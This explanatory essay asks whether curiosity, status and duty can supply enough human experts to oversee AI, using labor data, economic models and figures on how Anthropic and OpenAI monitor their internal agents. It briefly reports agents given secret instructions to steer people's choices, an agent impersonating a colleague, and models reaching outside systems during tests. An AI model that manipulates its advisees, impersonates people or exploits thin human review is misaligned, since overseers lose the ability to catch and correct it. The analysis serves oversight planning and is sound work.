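# Can non-market motives supply enough human experts to oversee AI?

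## What do oversight, expertise and non-market motives mean here?

Human oversight of AI means that people evaluate, audit and correct the work of AI systems and have the power to reject it. Hospitals, courts and software companies rely on such people to catch errors that technical safeguards miss. Oversight takes expertise, which most experts acquired at least partly because it led to a paid profession. That reason weakens if AI systems take over much of the paid work in a field, but people also master hard things because they like them, because others admire the result, or because they feel a duty to. Whether those motives could supply enough competent overseers depends a good deal on how one defines oversight, expertise and non-market motives.

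### What an overseer does

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as someone deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of hemorrhage.

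An emergency clinician evaluates the tool's work by reading a flagged scan and deciding whether the patient is bleeding. A senior radiologist audits the tool by checking recorded diagnoses for bleeds it missed or wrongly reported, and may find a pattern that no single scan would reveal. Correcting can mean fixing one output, as when a radiologist rewrites a wrong sentence in an AI-drafted report, or fixing the system, as when a developer retrains a model whose accuracy has slipped.

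These jobs differ in how often the work must be repeated. The clinician's reading is a one-off check, which serves a single case, so the next patient needs another. A shared check produces a result that everyone can reuse, such as confirmation by someone competent that a theorem holds or that a fix to a common software library works. The amount of expert labor oversight needs depends largely on the mix of these two kinds of check.

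If a clinician clicks "accept" on every report the tool drafts, the records will show human approval, but a wrong report would still go through. Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of human control" for cases where staff carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. Sometimes the approver lacks the power to intervene. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*).

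The ability to notice that something is wrong is harder to supply. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, value human expertise for the errors it helps detect, not for the approval itself. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency of people who work with an imperfect aid to miss problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Article 14 also provides for overseers to stay aware of this tendency, but that evidence suggests awareness will help little.

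An expert here is someone who can find a serious error in a given kind of work without relying on the system that produced it. A degree or skill in a neighboring field doesn't guarantee this ability. How much the expert has to know depends on the work. Some answers are quick to check, and anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number. But *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that the tasks where AI is most useful, such as ill-structured modeling and research-level argument, have no such bounded check, so verifying the answer takes full competence in the subject. Proof-checking software reduces the amount of mathematics that has to be checked this way, though somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove.

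### Reasons other than pay

A non-market motive is a reason, other than pay, sale or career advantage, to learn or do something. One such motive is intrinsic motivation, which is interest in or enjoyment of the activity itself. Psychologists who work on self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation, describe the reward on their *Intrinsic Motivation* page as a pleasure inseparable from the activity. Someone with this motive might read other people's code because they enjoy it.

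The status motive is the wish for recognition, rank or reputation. *Be careful what you wish for*, a psychology paper on people who seek status, defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. It cites abundant evidence that groups give status to members who seem willing to help and good at what the group needs. Status can therefore in principle reward a good auditor, but according to the paper, people grant less of it to those who seem to want it.

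The civic motive is a sense of duty to a community, a profession or the public good. Researchers use questionnaires to measure a closely related motive, public service motivation. QIC-WD's *Public Service Motivation*, a guide from a US center on the child-welfare workforce, quotes one item: "I consider public service my civic duty".

The distinction between market and non-market motives does not map exactly onto the better-known one between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Self-determination theory counts a motive as extrinsic if the person acts for a consequence separable from the activity, so people who volunteer out of duty or for glory fall into the same category as salaried employees. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, instead groups altruism with enjoyment, and reputation with career and money. For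 the supply of overseers, the useful distinction is whether a motive would persist if the market price of the skill fell.

Outside rewards can also weaken a person's own motives (crowding out) or strengthen them (crowding in). Economists call this effect motivation crowding.

### Would they go on if no employer could see?

The career motive is a market motive, even when the work is unpaid. Someone who works for free because it may lead to a job, a promotion or income looks like a volunteer and may also enjoy the work, but the career motive weakens when demand for the work falls. A student who reviews code for free in order to get hired loses that reason to continue once nobody hires reviewers. A reasonably good test for a non-market motive is whether the person would continue if no employer could ever see the work.

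In the question, the work is hidden only from employers. Friends, rivals and users can still see it, so a desire for status can count as a non-market motive. But the peers whose admiration an expert wants often do the hiring or know the people who do, and in such fields status and career motives will be hard to distinguish.

Some programmers spend evenings reviewing changes to open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone may read, use and modify. They may be maintainers, who decide what enters a program and handle its bug reports. In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) asked 242 open-source contributors about their reasons. On average, 91 percent agreed with the statements about fun and 85 percent with those about altruism, while 67 percent named career and 28 percent payment. Most evidently had several reasons, and a list of reasons can't show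 which one a person could lose and still contribute. Without career benefits, a programmer would probably still review changes, but on fewer evenings. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, for instance, found open-source activity about 16 percent higher among developers who moved for a job.

One should also discount the programmer's reply. In the studies that Omidmand and Nosratabadi pooled, every motive was at least as strongly related to people's stated intention to keep contributing as to the work they actually did, and the gap was larger for enjoyment, altruism and community feeling than for reputation, career and money. The two researchers had predicted this, reasoning that volunteers must find time outside their jobs and that people may overstate reasons that sound good.

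A professor who referees papers is a clearer case of non-market motives. Peer review, the assessment of a research paper by other researchers before publication, is usually unpaid, and universities see little of this work because journals commonly keep referees' names confidential. In IOP Publishing's *Peer Review Survey Insights 2020*, interest in the paper was the top motive at every career stage, and the publisher reported that very few of its reviewers used the fee discounts it offered as a reward. But Lauer, who surveyed German professors in four disciplines, found that in the softer disciplines interest, external motives and the professors' own submissions (a matter of returning the favor) all made them more likely to accept a review.

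So the professor would probably keep refereeing unseen. But the test identifies motives without settling who covers the professor's living costs, and a salary pays for the office, the library and most of the hours. If students stop paying to learn the subject and the university closes the department, the professor may feel the same duty but have far less time to act on it.

A retired engineer who audits public software has a non-market motive almost by definition, having no employer left to impress. But the engineer's judgment probably came from a few decades of paid work. A society could rely on people like this for a long time after the pay that supported their training had gone, and the shortage would show only when they stopped. The test for non-market motives is therefore worth applying both to doing the checks and to becoming able to do them.

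### Why the supply is in doubt

As AI does more of the work, the pay for some skills may fall while the need for people who can judge that work remains. This won't happen everywhere. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which draws together research on automation and on judgment, whether automation raises or lowers the expertise an occupation demands depends on which tasks are automated. Automating routine tasks leaves people with harder work, while automating expert tasks leaves them with easier work and makes their expertise less valuable. Some economists model human checking as the scarce input in an economy full of AI, which should make it well paid. However, people choose what to study years ahead, based on a guess about what will pay.

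The problem matters to writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces their contributions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they cannot run without human labor and thought. Competent overseers would preserve some of that dependence, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill as soon as they foresee its automation. They also doubt that oversight can help much for long, and they regard rules that require it as mostly a stopgap. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two versions of the disempowerment scenario, including theirs, and traces such accounts to a shared assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

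### Five conditions for "enough"

A large number of enthusiasts could still leave most AI work unchecked. The supply of overseers is enough only if five conditions hold.

1. There are enough people. The quantity to measure is verification capacity, the amount of competent human checking available in a period: the number of experts, times the hours they give, times what they can check per hour. A thousand experts who each give five hours a week (the median among the contributors whom Gerosa and colleagues surveyed) and check four items an hour get through 20,000 items a week. Gan and Gan use the same phrase more narrowly, for the ability to detect a specified error when the automated checker is unavailable. Without that ability the hours count for nothing.

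2. They are in the right fields. A surplus of people who can check chess analysis is no help with software that sets drug doses. Even within one field the roles differ. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, whose list of reviewers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 while the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to reach decisions, grew by only 32 percent. Each area chair ended up with more papers than before.

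3. They are willing to do dull or urgent checks. Interest picks its own problems, and much oversight is tedious. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites evidence that people's attention declines as they monitor a system that rarely fails. Other checks can't wait for the weekend, a security hole that attackers already know about being the obvious case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a list of four requirements for an effective overseer, and next to the power to intervene, enough knowledge and self-control (the overseer isn't exhausted or drunk) stands the motivation to do the job properly.

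4. They are independent of those they check. An expert who works for an AI developer, or hopes to, has a reason to go easy on it, so the career motive can spoil a check even while it supplies the hours. Reviewers need independence from the tool as well: one who asks the same model whether its answer is right has checked very little. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the EU's rule is that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

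5. Newcomers replace them as they retire. Gan and Gan work out what the delay costs. Suppose that a field needs 100 experts at all times, that it loses a tenth of its stock each period, and that a newcomer takes four periods to train. It has to start with about 137, because three rounds of losses bring 137 down to 100 before the first newcomers count. Losses can also come from disuse. After AI-assisted detection arrived in a group of colonoscopy centers, the share of procedures in which doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, though the study was observational and can't separate lost skill from a change in patients or effort. Some regulators already guard against this: a US reactor operator who wants to keep active status must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Training newcomers may be the harder part. *Ascertaining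 Learning* contends that the competence people need to oversee AI is the one that studying with AI is least likely to build.

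## Why might wages alone not supply enough overseers?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the most developed argument that the market will not supply enough people who can catch AI errors. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) In an ordinary labor market, a shortage should lead employers to raise wages, and the higher wages should draw newcomers into training. Curiosity, pride and duty would then be helpful but not necessary. The paper's argument is a mathematical model, so much depends on its assumptions.

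### Two costs that move apart

Catalini and colleagues line up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each task two costs. In the simplified version of the model, the first is:

> cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

Firms hand a task to AI agents once the cost of using them drops below the human wage. Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and the wage is 1. With computing power at 0.4, agents can profitably take over 40 percent of tasks. If computing power doubles, they can take over 80 percent, and soon after that they can take over all of them.

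> cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to discover a mistake. A compiler rejects bad code in milliseconds, while a venture capital fund may take years to learn that an investment was poor. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can foresee much of the outcome. A firm pays for a check only if it costs no more than the verification budget, which is the most the firm will spend on safety for that task.

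Better computers alone do not improve anything in the second formula. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. If people can afford to check half of all tasks, the doubling of computing power above moves the gap from minus 10 to plus 30 percentage points. The dangerous tasks are those that agents can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

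Much of this widening follows from the assumption that computing power grows without limit while human time doesn't. The model also counts any check a machine can perform, such as running a test suite, as automated work, so only the slow human checks count as verification. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could shorten feedback time, but they are much more skeptical of using AI to check AI, since a checker built like the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. That is plausible, but they assume the size of the effect rather than measure it.

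### Where the experts go

The "missing junior loop" concerns the supply of future experts. Catalini and colleagues treat experience as a stock that needs constant topping up:

> change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − decay

A junior who drafts contracts or fixes small bugs earns a wage and learns, as a by-product, what errors look like. When AI agents do that work for less, firms stop giving it to juniors, and the stock of experience shrinks as older experts retire or lose their skills. In a fuller version of the formula, schooling and practice multiply each other, so schooling without practice produces no experience. The balance varies by field, with theoretical physics depending more on schooling and entrepreneurship more on practice.

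Simulated practice could make up for lost on-the-job training. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate realistic training cases that teach faster than ordinary work does. But this practice produces nothing to sell, so a junior who used to learn while earning would have to pay for it or find someone else to pay.

The "codifier's curse" concerns experts who already exist. When a radiologist corrects an AI-drafted report, the hospital gets a better report and the developer may get a training example. The economic model therefore assumes that machine knowledge grows with every hour experts spend checking. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold corrections, but an expert who refuses just loses the fee to a colleague, so they sell their corrections.

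The curse also affects the supply of newcomers. A field where experts earn very well for five years and then train their own replacement is a poor choice for a student, so few people could enter it even while pay is high. The strength of the curse must depend on how far one correction carries over to the next case. It is probably strong for spotting a common coding error and weak for a judgment about one town's water system.

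Unchecked output also does harm that its producer doesn't bear. In the model, this harm equals the amount of agent work, times the share nobody reliably checks, times how far the agents have drifted from what people wanted. If experts check 400 of 1,000 units of agent work and the drift is 10 percent, the harm is 60 units. If agent work doubles and the experts still check only 400, the harm rises to 160. One example in the paper is a codebase that passes every functional test but contains a deep security flaw. It looks exactly like good code until someone exploits the flaw.

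A firm that deploys such code bears only part of the damage. It will spend on checking until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of its own losses. In the simplest case, a firm that bears a tenth of the damage does a tenth of the checking that would be best for everyone.

### Shouldn't scarcity raise the pay?

The strongest objection is that all of this makes expert checking more valuable. This follows from the model, which treats expert judgment and routine production as complements, so an abundance of one raises the value of the other. With equal weights on the two, a fourfold rise in routine output doubles what an extra unit of expert judgment contributes to effective labor. But the core version of the model takes the wage and the verification budget as given, so it leaves out the response to scarcity that the objection relies on.

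Catalini and colleagues do consider experts' pay in an extension, and argue that it can make things worse. Suppose an expert with four times the experience commands eight times the pay. Each check then takes a quarter of the time and costs twice as much, so some firms drop out of the market. But a high wage should still attract trainees, and more trainees should eventually bring the wage down. The extension therefore doesn't answer the objection. Better replies explain why the trainees might not come, or might not come in time.

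Training takes years. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if entry-level hiring falls today. The number of trained seniors doesn't change until the missing cohort would have matured, and then it falls slowly. If 3.3 percent of seniors leave each year, half of the eventual decline takes about 21 more years. A shortage that starts this way raises wages long after the best time to train people. But the model also has a faster effect, in which cheap AI output immediately increases the work facing a fixed number of evaluators. This could raise their pay early enough to serve as a warning. The prediction about seniors remains untested because the first affected cohorts are still young.

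Another reply is that employers hire checkers only when errors cost them something. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire experts in health care, finance and defense, where liability or regulation makes failure expensive, but not where harm is diffuse. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, describes a similar threshold, in which an inspection is worth buying only if its reliability times the value at stake exceeds its cost. An inspection that is 50 percent reliable, with $100 at stake, is worth at most $50. Cao gives law as an example of a field that stays above the threshold. Courts sanctioned attorneys for filing briefs with citations that AI had invented, which gave attorneys good reason to check, and Cao reports that they now do. This example is encouraging for people who think the market can work, although the demand for checking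 arose only after judges imposed sanctions.

Every firm might want senior experts in 2040 and still find it sensible to let others train them. A firm that spends three years teaching someone to audit code bears the whole cost, and a rival can then hire the auditor away. The economist Gary Becker's textbook answer is that trainees pay for portable skills themselves by accepting low wages. That worked partly because a junior's routine work was worth something to the firm. If an AI agent does the same work for almost nothing, even a very low wage can be more than the junior's work is worth, and the trainee would need savings, a loan or a patron.

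These replies apply more in some cases than in others. Wages will probably supply most of the overseers needed where training is short and mistakes badly hurt whoever makes them. The market looks weakest at supplying skills that take a long time to learn and whose absence mainly hurts strangers, and many shared checks need such skills.

### Are juniors already losing their way in?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, through June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations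 was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15 percent in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from fewer hires rather than more departures, and it is largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to hand over tasks rather than to get help with them. Both findings fit the missing junior loop, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

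Interest rates are one rival explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and higher rates slow hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, mostly aren't the ones exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity reduced the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

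Overhiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation for the gap. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, the first 13 of which reversed that gain. But the reversal was complete by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years. A US tax change may also have made software developers more expensive, since from 2022 companies could no longer deduct research and development spending immediately. If that or a technology slump explained the gap, excluding technology firms and computing jobs should shrink it a lot, but doing so hardly changed it.

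Accounting for education weakens the AI explanation more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. Because AI-exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, adjusting for education may remove either a rival cause or part of AI's own effect, and nobody can yet tell which. National survey data for 2022 to 2024 also show a gap of only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records for the same period.

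The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that, after accounting for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024. According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT's release. It also cites New York Fed researchers who found that junior and senior job postings in exposed occupations fell at similar rates. Gan found that white-collar occupations heavy in producing things, rather than judging them, had grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break in that trend after 2022.

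Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. This need not contradict the payroll results, because a graduate who would have become a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

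It seems fairly clear that fewer young people are starting careers in occupations exposed to AI, and AI probably accounts for some of this since 2024, though no one knows how much. The cause matters to the supply of overseers mainly because it affects how long the shortfall will last. A cohort that high interest rates kept out of auditing will be just as absent in 2040 as one that AI kept out, but a shortfall in new entrants due to interest rates ends when rates come down.

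In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026, randomly assigning them to imagine a lasting need for extra help with either standardized or complex entry-level tasks. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new hire for complex tasks than for standardized ones, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Juniors who can already exercise judgment may therefore still find work, but people used to develop that judgment by doing standardized tasks. Juniors also face competition from experienced workers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that workers with at least ten years' experience submitted 30 percent of applications for US entry-level jobs in May 2026.

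### Does judgment pay better yet?

If people who can check AI's work were already scarce, pay for experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI should be rising, but there are only weak signs of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure. In exposed jobs, starting pay rose modestly faster for older hires, but pay grew more slowly for people who stayed with their employer. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, so they could miss a premium for top experts.

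Job growth looks better for the optimists. Among white-collar occupations, Gan found that those involving more evaluation (inspecting, judging quality, coaching) grew faster from 2019 to 2025, by roughly 10 percent for each standard deviation. But that period includes the pandemic, and growth in such jobs doesn't establish that AI raised the demand for checking. The German managers thought human oversight mattered a little more for complex tasks, by 0.15 points. Yet they expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers, though by less than their hiring of juniors, whereas Rost and Stephany had predicted that hiring of experienced workers would increase. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the shift of human work toward verification as so far "barely visible in field labor-market data".

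AI plainly creates paid work for experts in one area. Developers hire them to rate and correct model output, at wages that Catalini and colleagues describe as high, which may persuade some people to keep up their expertise. But this work has two weaknesses as a source of overseers. The company that pays the experts is the one whose product needs checking, and it often uses their work to train its next model, which is a clear case of the codifier's curse.

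If a weak market for juniors puts students off computing, the effect on oversight will take years to appear. Students who start a four-year degree now will graduate around 2030 and won't be senior reviewers until well after that. Competence might fall less than enrollment, because students who come mainly for the salary would probably be the first to choose other fields. But most of those who stayed would presumably still expect the degree to lead to a job.

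## How much expert oversight does AI need?

A future shortage of experts matters only if the remaining experts can't check all the work that needs checking, and there is no agreed estimate of how much work that is. The law doesn't provide one either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify how many overseers there should be or how long they should spend, apart from a two-person rule for biometric matches. AI developers publish some figures on how much their agents produce, fewer on how much of it people review, and almost none on how long each review takes. We can still use these figures to make a rough estimate and see which assumptions affect it most.

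### The share that gets checked

Gan, in the same paper that models how a fall in junior hiring eventually reduces the number of seniors, gives a formula for the share of output that gets checked:

> share checked = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G)}

G is the number of outputs that need checking, say 1,000 reports a week, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the human time each one takes. If each report takes half an hour, the human load, κ × G, is 500 hours a week. V is the time competent people have for the job. If they have 250 hours a week, they can cover half the load. The symbol m is the share of checking that a machine can do at any volume, for example by running a test suite. The "min" only stops the result from going above 100 percent when the experts have more time than they need.

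With m at 0.2 and enough people for half the load, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. Gan calculates that this share falls to 40 percent if output doubles. If output grows tenfold, the same 250 hours cover a twentieth of the load, and the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 percent. It can't fall below 20 percent, because the amount machines check grows in proportion to output. At very high volumes, machines do almost all the checking that still happens.

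To get back to 60 percent, a firm could hire enough people to multiply its checking hours by ten, going from about 6 full-time checkers to about 63. It could also keep the same staff and raise m from 0.2 to about 0.58. Most firms would presumably rather buy software than hire 57 experts, though some kinds of work are hard to check automatically.

The formula treats κ as fixed, but in practice it varies. At ICLR, the machine-learning conference, Gan found that the number of reviews per paper had held at about four since 2021 even as submissions grew. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers express less confidence in them. Every paper still gets reviewed, so the share checked remains 100%, but each check has probably become less thorough.

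Gan also points out that the formula leaves out how often unchecked work is wrong and how reviewers divide their attention. It therefore gives the same score to a firm that checks the riskiest 24 percent of its output and a firm that checks the first 24 percent to arrive.

### What two AI developers check now

The best public figures come from AI developers that monitor their own agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both use agents internally to write code and do research. At both companies, other AI models check the transcripts, which record what an agent read, wrote and did, and flag those that seem to show misbehavior. People read some of the flagged transcripts.

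Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Automated filtering and AI summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September.

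Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. This implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate, from an account of its monitoring that OpenAI published in March 2026, that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the company's internal coding transcripts were sent to people for review. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI had by then monitored tens of millions of transcripts over five months, and about 1,000 had triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to its safety and security staff. None triggered the highest level. The range is wide because the total is imprecise, since 1,000 is 0.01 percent of 10 million and 0.001 percent of 100 million.

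OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 45 a week, close to Anthropic's 50, although Anthropic's weekly volume seems to have been at least ten times larger. Two companies are too few to prove anything, and many of OpenAI's alerts came from staff testing the system. Still, if reviewers' time rather than the amount of suspicious activity determined how much people read, one would expect similar numbers at such different volumes.

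The March figures also describe an older system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. With more layers, people could see fewer cases or better-chosen ones.

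These rates cover only safety monitoring. Engineers also review code before it goes into use, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's output. It is unclear how thorough that review is, since Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic admitting that its teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

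### What it would take to read every flag

If an expert needed 15 minutes to judge each flagged transcript (an illustrative figure), reading all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours a week, or about 625 people working full time, for one platform at one company. The 50 that people read now would take about 12 hours, about a third of one person's working week.

The 15 minutes is an assumption, because neither company seems to have published a measured time. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, it is enough for about 3,600 words. Many transcripts must be far longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed failed runs of AI agents and dropped seven whose records exceeded 200,000 characters, on the grounds that nobody reads that much in one pass. A record just under the limit would take more than two hours to read.

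A reviewer can't save much time by reading only the end of a run, either. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through and had its visible result much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so a patient reviewer could often have caught it. The percentages are rough because an AI model annotated the runs. The sample also contains only failures, whereas a reviewer at a company doesn't know in advance whether anything went wrong.

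The average review could also take less than 15 minutes. An obvious false alarm might take one minute, and AI summaries shorten the reading, although Anthropic has not extensively evaluated how well its summaries and human reviews work. Reviewing the weekly flags would take about 210 people at an average of 5 minutes per flag and 5,000 at an average of two hours. The estimate of 625 is therefore accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

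Pistillo and colleagues give timings for one case at OpenAI. The monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The reviewer may have spent much of that time waiting for someone else, but the timings suggest that a real incident takes far more of a reviewer's time than a false alarm.

Incidents also produce flags in bursts. If one incident set off 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. A company would surely assign more staff, but it would have to find people who know what to look for, so it needs more reviewers available than its average workload requires.

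The breadth of the filter affects the workload even more than the reading time does. After Anthropic found that its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, it searched some 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At 15 minutes each, people would have needed 2.3 million hours, or about 1,150 working years. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search of those chats for harmful biological content, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. At the same pace, people could read those in about 300 hours, a week's work for seven or eight of them. A narrow search can leave few enough transcripts for people to read, as long as the model doing the filtering doesn't miss much.

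### When each case matters

A monitoring team can leave most transcripts unread because most of them don't matter individually. Measured review rates are much higher for medical diagnoses, because each one matters to a patient.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much human review an AI agent needs before a hospital could rely on it for clinical audits. A typical question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard, and gives a verdict with a stated confidence. The researchers, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, looked for the cheapest rule for deciding which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician, while still meeting a target reliability for the combined system. They then tested this rule on cases they had held back.

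One study tested 16 agent systems on 750 past cases. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8 percent and Sonnet 5 at 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, the system with GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of its cases to a person, and the system with Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would pick the system that needs about a third more of its clinicians' time. Such differences arise because some agents make it easier to tell which of their answers are wrong.

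Both rates look high for such a small improvement. If a clinician checked a random 13 percent of Sonnet 5's cases and fixed every error among them, the system would reach 76 percent on average. Chatrath and colleagues require statistical evidence from the held-back cases that the system meets the target, so it has to score somewhat above 76 percent. That probably explains much of why the rates are higher than 13 percent. Some of the human effort therefore goes toward establishing confidence in the system, in addition to correcting errors.

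The target is also low, since a system that meets it can still be wrong in almost one case in four. If reviewers were perfect but had no clue which answers were wrong, they would have to check 82 percent of an agent's cases to raise its accuracy from 72.5 to 95 percent. Better agents and better confidence estimates would reduce that figure, possibly by a lot. But the tests used past records of one kind of work, not live hospital cases, so they don't justify applying 30 or 40 percent to other fields.

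### Every output, a sample or the big decisions

Clinicians in the READY tests would read roughly 300,000 times as large a share of the agent's work as Anthropic's reviewers do. Estimates of the oversight that AI needs can differ this much without any disagreement about the facts, because they answer different questions. With Anthropic's volume and the assumed 15 minutes, the workload looks like this:

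| What people read each week | Transcripts | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| Every transcript | 50–100 million | 312,500–625,000 |
| Every flagged transcript | 100,000 | 625 |
| A random sample | 3,000 | 19 |
| The present selection | 50 | about a third of one |

Nobody proposes that experts read everything an AI writes, and sometimes doing so would be pointless. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) behind OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. But the result was a proof that a computer could verify, so mathematicians could ignore nearly all of them. Most AI work, including a patient's audit, doesn't end in something so easy to confirm.

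People can estimate how often agents misbehave by reading a random sample of transcripts. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent sure that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. The same sample size works for 50 million transcripts or 500 million, so the number of reviewers needn't grow with the agents' output. Anthropic's 50 weekly readings can't provide this estimate because they come from transcripts that a monitor already flagged as suspicious, so they reveal little about what the monitor misses.

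But a rate of one in 1,000 still allows 50,000 bad transcripts a week out of 50 million. To be equally sure that the rate is below one in a million, people would have to read 3 million transcripts, which would take 18,750 full-time readers. Even a perfect sample only measures the problem, and won't stop an agent that is doing damage unless that agent is in the sample.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions that only people may authorize, such as starting a very large training run, deploying a model, or weakening the oversight of agents. This could keep the number of experts needed small. If a company made 20 such decisions a week and spent 40 expert hours on each, it would need 20 people. They would have to be very good, though, and able to form their own views. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favor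 one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86 percent of the time. Experts who have to work through a decision without the agent's help may need much more than 40 hours.

Some serious errors also come from steps that don't look like big decisions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent renamed its own account Alex Turner, sent the question to someone else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Renaming an account would not be on any list of important decisions, but in a real company, with more valuable permissions, an improvised step like this could do lasting harm before anyone checked.

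### The people available

The only large headcount of people who check AI systems for a living comes from the UK. The government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms there supplied AI assurance (testing, auditing and certifying AI systems) and that about 12,500 people worked in the business. Only 84 of the firms specialized in it, and the 12,500 presumably include salespeople and managers, so the number who could find a serious error themselves must be smaller.

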